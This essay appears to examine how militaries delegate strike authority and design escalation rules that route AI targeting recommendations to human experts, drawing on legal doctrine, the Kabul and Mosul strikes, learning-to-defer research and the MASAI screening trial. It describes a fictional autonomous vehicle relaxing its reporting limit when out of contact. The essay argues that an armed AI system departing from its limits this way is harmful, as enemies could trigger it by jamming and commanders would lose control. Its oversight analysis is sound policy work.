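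The Pentagon removed the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that cut-off values were critical because they forced commanders to discuss how much civilian harm was acceptable. The same article mentions field commanders who had wanted to make strikes that the cut-off prevented. Holewinski has the stronger argument on delegation because without a number, even a crude one, a subordinate has to guess how much harm the commander will accept.

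### Command by negation at sea

A fleet's senior officer may be far away when an enemy attacks one of its ships. The U.S. Navy therefore divides the fight among several warfare commanders, such as one for air and missile defense and another for anti-submarine warfare. *JP 3-32*, the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for maritime operations, requires each commander to act without delay and keep the senior officer informed. The senior officer does not approve these actions beforehand but can stop them. Americans call this command by negation, and allied navies call it command by veto.

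This practice treats silence as permission, so it works only if the senior officer receives reports in time and can tell when one is wrong. In 1988 the captain of the *Vincennes* told his superior that he intended to fire at an approaching airliner, which he had mistaken for an Iranian fighter. The superior agreed on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first, but he had no independent view of it, so his agreement added almost no protection.

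The Navy also limits where it uses the practice. The warfare commanders counter threats to the fleet, while the senior officer keeps close control of power projection, which includes strikes on land. In the fictional headquarters, command by negation would suit the sensor moves, which are urgent and mostly reversible, but would be poorly suited to strikes near villages.

Software that acts unless a person objects resembles a warfare commander, except that it cannot be held accountable for its actions. The coordinator role in the same doctrine fits software better. Coordinators manage aircraft and other shared resources and carry out the tasks they receive, but they may not initiate actions on their own.

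### What a delegation should state

An article from the Marine Corps Association (2025) defines authority as "the power to perform some act" but notes that military authorities depend on the mission and the circumstances. A general who tells a colonel to "handle the launchers" specifies neither. A sound delegation states who holds the authority, which decisions it covers, its limits, how long it lasts, what reports are due and the grounds for withdrawing it. The general in the fictional headquarters might issue the following delegation.

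| Part | Order (invented) |
|---|---|
| Holder | The colonel who runs current operations by day and a named lieutenant colonel by night. Neither may pass the authority on. |
| Decisions covered | Strikes on missile launchers in Zone 4, an area of open desert. |
| Limits | Two sensors must confirm the launcher, one of them live. A software label does not count as confirmation. The damage estimate must show no civilians in the danger area. |
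| Assumption | Few herders use the zone before June. |
| Duration | 72 hours from 6 a.m. on Monday, after which the authority lapses unless the general renews it. |
| Reports due | A record of each strike within 30 minutes, any sign of civilian harm at once, and every claim of self-defense by the end of the shift. |
| Grounds for withdrawal | A strike outside the limits, herds at the wells, or a change to the software. Any of these suspends the authority until the general restores it. |

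The order makes a software update a reason for suspension because the general judged the risk based on the old version. The order cannot take away the right of self-defense, so it requires a report whenever someone uses that right.

In a coalition, the order should also specify whose rules apply. In the ninety-second scenario on The Cove, the officer has to ask the legal adviser during the countdown whether the partner's standard or their own applies, which someone could have settled the week before.

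Delegation on these terms saves a good deal of time. Suppose this order and similar ones give all 32 strikes to the two officers, who work 12-hour shifts and do nothing else. Each officer's sixteen ten-minute reviews fill 22 percent of a shift. Under the earlier queueing model, a strike waits about three minutes on average, and about 5 percent of strikes wait longer than 20 minutes. When the commander reviewed strikes, 22 percent waited longer than 20 minutes, even when the commander took strikes first.

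### Articles 86 and 87 and the Rome Statute

Command responsibility is a superior's liability for subordinates' crimes. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make commanders prevent breaches of the law by people under their control, suppress and report those that occur, and ensure that subordinates know their duties. Commanders who learn of a breach must, where appropriate, start disciplinary or criminal proceedings.

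Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not free superiors from penal or disciplinary responsibility if they failed to take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or repress it. This applies only if they knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that the subordinate was committing the breach or was going to.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, contains a similar rule. A commander is liable for crimes by forces under his effective command and control if three conditions are met: the crimes resulted from his failure to control the forces properly; he knew, or "should have known" in the circumstances, that they were committing or about to commit the crimes; and he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes or to refer them for prosecution. Britain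 and Australia have joined the treaty, but the United States has not.

The two tests treat an ignorant commander differently. Suppose a colonel has been approving unlawful strikes, and reports about them lie unread on the general's desk. Both tests could apply, because the general had the information. If the general never asked for reports, Article 86 is harder to apply, because the Yugoslavia tribunal read the similar rule in its own statute to require that information was actually available to the superior. The Rome Statute's wording seems to cover commanders who should have tried to find out, although judges have not settled how far that duty extends.

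Distance can also help a commander's defense. In 2018 the court's appeals chamber acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese leader whose troops had committed murder and rape in the Central African Republic. The majority thought the trial judges had overlooked the difficulties he faced as a remote commander in investigating and punishing these crimes.

Both articles are hard to apply to a machine's error because they start from a subordinate's breach or crime. Suppose the software labels a water tanker as a launcher, and the colonel approves the strike after an honest check. The software cannot commit a crime, and the colonel probably has not committed one either, so there may be no crime for the general to answer for. The knowledge tests are also hard to apply, because a general may know that two labels in every hundred are wrong without knowing that a subordinate is about to break the law.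 Nor can the general fulfill a duty to punish by disciplining software.

This gap is narrower than it first appears. A general who orders strikes with a system that he knows cannot tell tankers from launchers may be directly liable for attacking indiscriminately. Courts and scholars disagree about whether recklessness is enough for such a crime, which is one reason it matters that the UN mission used that word for the Minab strike. Military discipline also reaches further than the law on war crimes. American service members can be punished for negligent dereliction of duty, and superiors can remove a commander who has committed no offense. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* gives the example of a navy captain who is asleep in her cabin during a negligent collision but loses her command because she built the organization that was running the ship.

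The same standard makes sense for a general who delegates. After something goes wrong, the general should be able to show:

- why this officer was competent to hold the authority
- what instructions the officer received, including the limits of the software
- which reports came in, who read them and what they checked
- what the general changed when a report revealed a problem.

Formal qualifications prove only part of the first item. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) syllabus for the collateral-damage course includes practical exercises and recommends no more than 15 students per instructor. Graduates have learned the estimation method, but the general still needs other evidence that the colonel can recognize when an estimate rests on a bad assumption.

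The law gives generals an incentive to collect fewer reports, because reports could later prove what a general knew. Reports should therefore go up the chain of command automatically, with copies to someone outside the general's control.

### Moving strike authority down in Iraq and Syria

The American-led campaign against Islamic State moved authority over strikes down the chain of command in the middle of the war. At first, the head of U.S. Central Command had to decide how much risk to civilians was acceptable in a strike. In 2016, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*, the coalition gave that decision to the commander of the task force in the region or his deputy, a change that a spokesman described as "incremental." That December, a further directive allowed some coalition advisers with Iraqi troops to call in strikes without going through a strike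 cell, the team that normally vetted them.

The purpose was to help Iraqi and Syrian ground forces faster, and a commander in the region could probably judge better than one in Florida how urgently they needed help. But some units found a way around the remaining reviews. In 2021 The New York Times reported on Talon Anvil, a secret American strike cell that chose targets in Syria. Former members told the newspaper that from early 2017 the cell labelled nearly every strike as self-defense, even when the target was miles from any fighting, because defensive strikes faced far fewer restrictions. An Air Force officer who reviewed strikes said that in late 2018 the cell's parent task force claimed self-defense for about 80 percent of the strikes it called in.

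These accounts come mostly from unnamed former personnel, and a unit that supports troops in heavy fighting will have many genuine claims. Still, 80 percent is a high share for a force that usually worked behind the front line. A commander who counted the claims each week would have had reason to ask about them. The delegation left a category of strikes outside normal review, and the unit that benefited from this exemption also decided which strikes qualified.

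Civilian deaths rose in the same period, but the battle also moved into Mosul and Raqqa, where civilians were trapped in dense neighborhoods. On March 17, 2017, an American aircraft dropped a 500-pound bomb on two snipers in a building in Mosul. The building collapsed, and U.S. investigators counted at least 105 dead civilians. They concluded that neither the coalition nor the Iraqi troops who requested the strike knew people were sheltering inside, and that the bomb had set off explosives Islamic State had stored there. Some residents disputed that there were any explosives.

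If the investigation is right, a more senior approver would not have known about the families inside either, and American damage estimates do not predict secondary explosions. But a slower process might have left time to ask who was in the building, especially since bad weather had prevented surveillance on the previous two days. The self-defense claims are therefore better evidence about delegation than the Mosul strike, which mainly shows poor intelligence.

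### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On August 29, 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, an American strike cell followed a white Toyota around the city for about eight hours. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack using a similar car. The cell concluded that the driver was loading explosives and struck the car as an act of self-defense. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker who had been moving water containers. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

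Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike that autumn and found no violation of the law, including the law of war. He attributed the mistake to execution errors combined with communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the habit of fitting new evidence to an existing belief. Video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before launch, although Said thought the child was easy to miss. He recommended having someone in the strike cell challenge the team's interpretation, sharing more information among those involved, and reviewing the checks for civilians.

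General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, publicly accepted full responsibility for the strike, which killed ten people. In December, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted the advice of McKenzie and another general to punish no one. In practice, accountability amounted to only a public statement and a set of recommendations.

Requiring a general's approval would not have corrected the belief that this was the right car, because the general would have seen the same video and read the same reports. Minab supports the same conclusion, because senior planning did not correct the false record there, and no public evidence suggests that a junior officer with delegated authority chose the school.

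Investigators could measure the effect of delegation more directly by comparing strikes on similar targets in the same area before and after the authority moved, and by comparing self-defense strikes with other strikes. If delegation is the cause, the new holders of the authority should approve cases that the previous holders would have rejected on the same evidence, whereas if intelligence is the cause, both groups should make the same mistakes. No public study appears to have made this comparison.

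Published reviews seldom contain enough detail for outsiders to tell whether the approver or the information was at fault, and a finding that a strike was lawful does not show this either. After a 2023 strike aimed at an al-Qaida leader in Syria killed a farmer, Central Command concluded that the strike had complied with law and policy. It acknowledged "several issues that could be improved" but kept much of the investigation classified, according to ABC News' *US airstrike targeting al-Qaida leader in Syria killed a farmer*.

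### Mission command for machines

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending mission command to robots. The commander would state the intent and the limits, and the machine would work out how to achieve that intent within those limits. The paper's practical argument is sound. Constant human control needs a radio link that an enemy can jam, and it gives up much of the speed that armies want from autonomous machines.

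In a fictional example of the idea, a driverless vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander chooses one of three routes, tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed, and asks it to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the travel time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour. The commander approves when contact returns, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

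The story ends well because the vehicle relaxed a limit when nobody could answer. That is reasonable when the only downside is a few minutes of driving. An armed drone following the same principle would relax its limits whenever it lost contact, so an enemy could trigger the change by jamming the link. Hepworth and colleagues want their framework to cover all military AI, but we can learn little from an evacuation about whether it would be safe for strikes.

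Hepworth and colleagues also revise Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment of whether machines could meet the principles of mission command. Bunker's verdict was mixed on four of them: shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four to yes, two with qualifications, and leave mutual trust at no. They base these changes largely on the fictional vehicle, whose success they wrote into the story. They concede elsewhere that nobody in this field has defined machines' understanding or measures it.

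The colonel who found a launcher on Friday knew why the convoy mattered and could see that it had already docked. A machine might get this right too, and language models now handle plainly worded orders far better than the software of 2020. People also misread their commander's intent. But mission command relies on intent mainly in situations the order did not foresee, which are also the hardest to test in advance.

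*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* raises the familiar objection that a court cannot punish a robot. Filler's good reply is that weapons have never had to bear responsibility, because the commander who authorizes their use bears it. Filler adds that nobody may ethically or legally use a system whose behavior they cannot reliably understand in the setting where it is used, so a simpler machine may be preferable to a cleverer one.

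Punishment also works as a deterrent. A colonel stays within the limits of delegated authority partly because breaking them could end a career. Software can't be deterred this way, so engineers have to build the limits in and test them. Hepworth and colleagues would ensure accountability at the level of the whole unit, but that does not help, because each member can then blame another.

Armed forces can reasonably give machines the written parts of a delegation, such as the area, the duration, the permitted targets and the required reports. They should not rely on a machine to judge when the commander's intent justifies departing from those limits. If a weapon loses its communications link, its authority to start new attacks should normally end, with narrow exceptions for defenses that a commander has approved in advance.

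### The moral crumple zone

After an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and blaming the operator similarly protects the system and the organization behind it.

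One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out, which suggested to the operators that a valve had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the valve was stuck open. Early accounts nevertheless focused on operator error. She makes a similar argument about Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and pilots with little practice flying by hand at that altitude abruptly had to take over in a confusing situation.

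An officer with ninety seconds to approve a strike could easily be blamed for other people's decisions. Others chose the model, built the target file and set the deadline, but the officer's name is on the approval. Filler uses the term "moral car wash" for the reverse process, in which senior leaders dilute their responsibility and push accountability downward by claiming they lacked sufficient knowledge or control.

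Elish's idea does not excuse operators who really are careless, and it does not fit every failure. After the Kabul strike, nobody was blamed, not even the person nearest to it. An organization can fail by punishing a captain for a bad system, or by calling the whole event a system failure and holding nobody accountable.

A headquarters can reduce both risks before it delegates anything. The officer who receives the authority should have enough time to read the file, access to the evidence behind the recommendation and the power to refuse without penalty. If any of these was missing, an inquiry should start with whoever set up the arrangement. If the officer had all three and approved without checking the recommendation, the officer should answer for that, and the commander should explain why nobody noticed the habit earlier.

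### Records an inquiry would need

An inquiry can draw these distinctions only if it can reconstruct the decision. The Cove proposes that a unit's record of each AI-derived strike should name the model, its confidence, the evidence used for verification and any doubts about the training data. That covers the software fairly well but leaves out much of the human side. A fuller record would contain:

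- the written delegation in force, the person who used it and any claim of self-defense
- the recommendation as it appeared on the screen, with its rank and the alternatives beside it
- the software version, and the source and date of each important piece of data
- when the officer opened the file, what the officer examined and when the officer decided
- the advice given, any objections and the officer's reason in a sentence or two
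- the observed result and any later correction.

Software can capture most of this automatically, and the Senate's draft defense bill would require some of it. The officer only has to write the reason. If each reason takes one minute, the 32 delegated strikes would take two people a combined 32 minutes a day. Officers may paste in the same sentence each time, but investigators could learn something from that too.

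In a striking claim about missing records, Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that when reporters asked about AI-enabled strikes that led to civilian deaths in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon replied that it could not determine whether AI was used. The claim goes back to Airwars' joint investigation with The Independent, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), but the original exchange was narrower and more confusing.

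A strike in early February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. American forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that night. Later that month, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find the targets. When Airwars asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process," then added that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described.

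Taken literally, the second answer is only about whether one strike can be matched to Moore's public statement. It does not establish that the military lacks records for every strike that night, and a spokesperson may not have had access to the files. But it makes the first answer hard to trust. If the investigators had checked a reliable log of AI use, the military should have been able to say whether Moore's description covered this strike. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and found that they did not cover the technology used to choose targets, so investigators who reported "no indication" of AI may not have looked for it.

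Other facts about the case are unsettled. According to an earlier Airwars assessment, the military had admitted two civilian deaths from that night without saying whether they occurred in Iraq or Syria, while the 2026 investigation refers to one. One source had listed al-Rawi as a militia member, but most sources, including people Airwars interviewed, disagreed. Hehir's plural "strikes" and "deaths" therefore go beyond what the exchange supports, but her concern about records is fair.

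Labelling the use of AI is feasible. Airwars reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of the Maven program, has created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. To be useful in an inquiry into a strike, the disclosure would have to stay attached as the product passed from the agency to an analyst, into a target file and on to the officer who approved the attack.

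## Setting the rules that send cases to an expert

The commander of the fictional headquarters decides 24 of the day's 600 recommendations. Of the other 576, two are strikes that the staff prepare for a higher headquarters, and 574 can be delegated. The three expert reviewers together have time for only 168 six-minute reviews a day, so they cannot review most of the 576. Escalation rules are the written conditions that determine which cases they review. The rules work best when they send experts the cases in which a review is likely to prevent the most harm, which are often not the cases with the lowest machine confidence.

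### Three kinds of rule

A fixed trigger sends a case to an expert whenever the case has a listed feature, such as a target within 500 meters of a protected site, two sources that disagree about what the object is, or evidence older than a set number of days. Fixed triggers are easy to write and audit, and they leave a tired officer no discretion over whether to refer a case. But they are crude, because a strike 501 meters from a hospital is hardly safer than one at 499 meters, yet only the closer one would go to an expert.

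A low-confidence rule sends a case to a person when the software's confidence score falls below a chosen threshold. Most recognition software attaches such a score to its output, and if the scores are well calibrated, labels with a score of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division of labor, in which operators monitor single outputs, domain experts review borderline cases and developers watch the system's behavior over time. The rule's drawback is that a score covers only the question the software was built to answer, so a truck can score 0.99 as a missile launcher whether or not it is parked beside a school.

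An expected-loss rule combines the chance of an error with the harm the error would do. It takes more work than the others because someone has to estimate both.

The Minab school strike is a rough test of these rules. A protected-site trigger would probably have missed the school because the record listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. A disagreement trigger would have worked only if the targeting software could read the separate system in which an analyst reportedly logged the change in 2019. No public evidence indicates that the software gave the site a low score. A trigger based on the age of the data would have caught the error if the date in the file showed when someone last examined the evidence rather than when someone last copied the record. The existing revalidation rule had not prevented the error, but staff can ignore a general backlog more easily than a rule that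 holds a specific file until someone checks it.

### Commander's critical information requirements

Armed forces used reporting by exception long before they had this software. Commander's critical information requirements, or CCIRs, are the few things a commander must know to decide in time. Joint Staff J7's *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), a paper by trainers who observe American headquarters, divides them into two groups. Priority intelligence requirements concern the enemy and the environment, such as whether launchers have moved within range of a port. Friendly force information requirements concern the commander's own side, such as whether a rocket battalion has fallen below the 180 rockets it needs.

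Most of the paper's advice also applies to escalation rules. Staffs should write the requirements during planning, when they have time to think, tie them to the decisions they support, and review them as the mission changes. They should keep the requirements separate from "wake-up criteria," the events for which a commander wants to be woken, because many of those events are tactical and distract the commander from larger decisions.

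The trainers also warn against keeping a CCIR at a higher level after the commander has delegated the decision, because this adds reports and slows subordinates. In the fictional headquarters, an exception among the strikes delegated to the colonel should therefore go to an expert who advises the colonel. If every exception went to the general, the general would soon have as much work as before delegating.

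The trainers base this advice on observation and offer no measurements. CIMSEC's *The Currency of Mission Command* calls CCIRs "a misunderstood and misapplied tool." One likely reason is that commanders tie them to events they can predict. NDU Press (2024) describes CCIRs as gaps in what the commander and staff know, but a staff can list only the gaps it is aware of.

In the U.S. Army's planning manual, "exceptional information" includes facts that would have answered a commander's critical information requirement (CCIR) if anyone had thought to write it. *Timely & Effective Decisions in Complex Environments*, by Honorato and McConnell, gives an example from an exercise at the Army's National Training Center. Visiting units always put their counter-fire radar, which locates enemy guns, on the same hill, and the opposing force knew it. A warrant officer with ten years' experience in radar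 crews found a spot with a poorer view but better concealment. The radar survived and helped destroy the opposing artillery. McConnell served in the warrant officer's unit, so this is a participant's recollection, but it is still a sound example, because no listed requirement prompted anyone to question the usual hill.

A headquarters should let anyone, including a junior analyst, send a case to an expert without citing a listed reason. If several people do so for similar cases, the staff probably need to add a reason to the list.

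### What a review is worth

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, treats the oversight of AI agents as a matter of allocating attention, where older systems needed commands. The expected-loss rule is a way to do that allocation with numbers:

benefit of review = p × L × r

Here p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, L is the loss if a wrong recommendation goes ahead, and r is the chance that the reviewer catches the error. When experts have limited time, the staff divide each review's benefit by the minutes it takes and start with the highest result. This gets close to the most benefit possible, as long as each review is short compared with the total time available.

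| Case (all figures invented) | p | L | r | Benefit | Minutes | Benefit per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike on a launcher two kilometers from a village | 0.02 | 500 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 6 | 1.33 |
| Addition of a fuel depot to the target list | 0.2 | 20 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 3 | 1.20 |
| Label on a vehicle in empty desert | 0.4 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 2 | 0.36 |

A low-confidence rule would send the desert label to an expert first, because it has a 40 percent chance of being wrong. The expected-loss rule would send the strike recommendation first, even though it is 98 percent likely to be right, and the desert label last, because a mistake there would do little harm and an analyst can correct it later.

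The top two cases would switch places if the strike's true chance of error were 1 percent rather than 2, because its result would halve to 0.67 and fall below the depot's. Few headquarters could tell these two rates apart, because doing so with reasonable reliability takes about 2,300 checked cases of each kind.

The formula also leaves out the harm a reviewer can do by rejecting a sound recommendation. Suppose reviewers wrongly reject 5 percent of sound strikes, and each lost opportunity counts as a loss of 60 on the same scale. The staff should then subtract 0.98 × 0.05 × 60, or 2.94, from the benefit of reviewing the strike, which lowers its result to 0.84 per minute. If an expert cannot open the file before the deadline, r is zero and the review has no benefit.

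So the staff should not give much weight to the difference between 1.33 and 1.20. The desert label's low ranking is more certain, because its result would have to more than triple to exceed the depot's.

### Who sets the loss

The values of L in the table mean that one wrong strike near the village is as bad as 25 wrongly listed depots or 250 wrong labels. No data can establish those ratios, so choosing them is a command judgment that the commander has to make. If a contractor fills in the numbers because the software requires them, the contractor has made that judgment for thousands of cases. Few commanders could name a number unprompted, but a staff can ask easier questions, such as how many wrongly listed depots the commander would accept to avoid one wrong strike.

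Some losses should not be weighed against an expert's time. Suppose the staff gave a mistaken strike on a hospital a loss of 10,000 and estimated the chance of error at one in 100,000. With the table's r and minutes for the strike, a review would be worth 0.013 per minute, far less than a review of the desert label. The case would never reach an expert, although the duty to verify a target applies to every attack. A fixed trigger avoids this by sending the case to an expert however small the estimated chance of error.

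A rule that every hospital case gets an expert review still implicitly sets a value on hospitals, because every expert minute spent on them is taken from something else. That is a good reason to keep the list of fixed triggers short, but it doesn't mean the commander should enter a number. Subordinates and investigators can easily check whether someone obeyed the rule, whereas a low value in a ranking could go unnoticed for months.

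### From the reject option to learning to defer

The mathematics of escalation began with machines that read printed characters. In papers published in 1957 and 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when such a machine should reject a character and leave it to a person. If the penalty is 1 for an error and d for a rejection, the machine should answer only when its most likely answer has a probability of at least 1 − d. If d is 0.1, that probability must be at least 90 percent. Chow's "reject option" is the exact form of the low-confidence rule, and it is optimal if the probabilities are accurate, all errors carry the same penalty and all rejections carry the same penalty.

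The last assumption fails when the person is better at some cases than at others. David Madras and colleagues started research on "learning to defer" in 2018, and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag developed it in 2020. This approach trains a system to compare the machine's likely accuracy with the person's. Suppose the software is right about 70 percent of night images and the analyst about only 60 percent. The software should keep those images, however low its confidence. If it is right about 95 percent of bridges and the analyst about 99 percent, the bridges should go to the analyst. Chow's rule would do the opposite in both cases. In the expected-loss formula, learning to defer means estimating r separately for each kind of case.

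Early versions of the method put no limit on how many cases the person received. In 2024 Jean Alves and colleagues assigned cases to several experts with individual workload limits, using advance estimates of each expert's errors. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method that does not need advance estimates because it learns each person's abilities as the cases arrive. A queue keeps each person's share of the work near a long-run target.

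*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) adds waiting time to the decision about when to consult an expert. A language model either answers a question or sends it to an expert who may already have a backlog, so the delay from sending a case depends on how many others are waiting. The system learns the right answer only for the cases it sends, after the expert answers them.

Other recent work drops the assumption that the expert's accuracy is constant. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), accuracy varies with the number of cases the person has handled, and the system must keep that number between a lower and an upper limit. The count never falls, even if the person rests while the AI takes cases. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) includes experiments in which experts come and go and their accuracy drifts anywhere between perfect and random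 guessing. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) also addresses changes in expert accuracy.

This research is more useful to a headquarters for its structure than for its numbers. The fatigue study scores accuracy alone, and the main experiments in the study of varying experts apply the same penalty to every mistake, plus a small penalty for consulting an expert, so a wrong label in the desert counts as much as a wrong strike near a village. These methods can help estimate who will catch an error and how long the case will wait, but the commander still has to supply L.

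### The MASAI breast-screening trial

The best-measured evidence on using software scores to direct experts' attention comes from breast screening. European programs normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, although very few of the women have cancer. In southwest Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a procedure in which an AI score determined how many radiologists read the images.

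*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists looked at the marks only after reading the images without them. Two radiologists, the standard number, read any examination the software failed to process. Using two reviewers when the software fails is a sensible default for a targeting staff as well.

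*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported workload and detection for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
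|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower, but the margin of uncertainty runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial therefore shows that the AI procedure did not raise that rate by more than 20 percent, the limit the trial's designers had set, but it does not show that the procedure reduced the number of cancers missed.

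The scores separated the cases well. Among the first 80,000 women, one in 14 examinations with a score of 10 led to a detected cancer, compared with about one in 5,000 with scores of 1 to 7. A second radiologist would probably have found very little in the low group. The radiologists also used their own judgment. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1 percent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39 percent of them.

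Two features of the trial limit what a headquarters can take from it. First, the AI group had suspicious spots marked and scores displayed in addition to a new division of reading, so the extra detections may have come more from the marks than from the sorting. Second, a radiologist read every examination, so the trial supports replacing two expert readings with one, whereas a headquarters that escalates only exceptions leaves most cases with no expert reading. AJMC quotes Gommers as saying that the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads, which is a more modest step than removing expert reading from most cases.

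### Why the result may not carry over to war

A staff could use a bad escalation rule for a whole campaign without finding out, because the evidence after a strike may be under rubble in territory the attacker cannot enter, and an investigation may take months or never happen. Breast screening programs get more reliable feedback. A biopsy usually settles whether a recall was right, and the cancer registry shows the interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, within about two years. The people who run the program can then correct the recall threshold.

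Unlike a tumor, an enemy also adapts to the scoring. If it learns that targets within 500 meters of a school get a slow review, it can park its launchers 400 meters from one. It can use decoys to flood the experts with doubtful cases, or make a civilian convoy look so much like a military one that the software labels it military with high confidence. The rate of cancer among Swedish women changes little from year to year, but the share of trucks that carry missiles can change overnight, which would make last week's well-calibrated scores wrong.

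The trial's method is more applicable to military decisions than its result. In an exercise, a headquarters could plant known errors in several hundred target files, assign the files at random to two escalation procedures, and compare how many errors go undetected under each. This would give the staff more evidence than it has now, though it would not reproduce a thinking enemy.

### Confident errors and shared errors

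A rule that sends only low-confidence cases to an expert will miss errors the model makes with high confidence. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* shows that such errors can persist after a software update. The newer version of a commercial mammography program gave its top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent with the older version. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the share barely changed, from 45.0 to 44.5 percent. Some of those cancers were probably not visible at the time, so no software could have found them all. Still, a headquarters should be wary when a vendor reports better accuracy on targets that analysts have already identified correctly.

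An expected-loss rule does better only if the staff estimate p from something other than the software's own score, such as the age of the data, the number of independent sources and the error rate in earlier cases of the same kind. They can learn that error rate only from cases somebody has checked, which is one reason to audit a random sample of the cases that no rule selected.

Escalation also fails when the expert makes the same mistake as the software. If both rely on one outdated record, the expert will confirm the error and everyone will feel more certain. Suppose the expert in the village strike sees only the file the software used, so the chance of catching the error is 0.1. The review is then worth 0.17 per minute, less than reviewing the desert label. A staff can often gain more by giving the expert a fresh image or a second database than by adding another expert.

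It may also help for the expert to form a view before seeing the machine's output. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews medical studies in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Another Swedish breast-screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the software's results from the radiologists while they read. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that an examination scoring above a set threshold went to a joint conference even if no radiologist had selected it. This saves no reading time before the conference, but it reveals disagreements between human and machine because neither has influenced the other. A headquarters could have time to do this for strikes, but not for hundreds of image labels.

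### Too many alerts

Rules that catch more errors also flag more sound cases. As a hypothetical example, suppose 2% of recommendations are wrong, and a rule flags 90% of the wrong ones and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, it flags 18 errors and 196 sound cases. Because about 11 in 12 flagged cases are sound, the expert reviewing them will be tempted to hurry, even through the cases that contain errors.

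Hospital alerts show how much of a busy person's attention a poor rule can waste. In a 2006 review of drug-safety alerts, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of them. An override is often correct, so these figures do not measure doctors' mistakes. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, at the University of Michigan's hospital. It raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients and still missed two-thirds of those who developed sepsis.

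Experts can review cases carefully even when a high share of them are false alarms. The MASAI radiologists did well with a high-risk group in which 13 of every 14 examinations had no detected cancer. Most were experienced, and they could expect to learn from biopsies which recalls had been right. An expert in a headquarters gets much less of that feedback.

Alerts also multiply because staffs add a trigger after every accident and rarely remove one. Ten triggers that each independently flag 3 percent of cases will together flag 26 percent. When adding a trigger, staff should estimate how many minutes it will take each day and which existing reviews it will displace. A trigger that has flagged hundreds of cases without exposing an error is a candidate for removal, unless it guards against one of the losses to which the commander refused to assign a value.

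### Thresholds that slip under pressure

The quickest way to shorten a growing queue is to loosen a rule. An operations officer might lower the confidence level below which cases are reviewed from 0.9 to 0.8, see no harm that afternoon, and keep the new setting. Most of the cases this removes would have been fine, so each change looks harmless. People can also keep the rule but change its inputs, for example by entering the date they copied a record as the date they checked it. The self-defense claims in Syria followed the same pattern, since the strike cell's choice of category determined how much review a strike got.

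Theory partly supports the officer. If sending a case does more harm when the backlog is longer, the cutoff should rise when the experts are busy, because every new case delays others that may be worth more. All three cases in the earlier table would get a review at a cutoff of 0.3 per minute, but only the strike would at 1.25.

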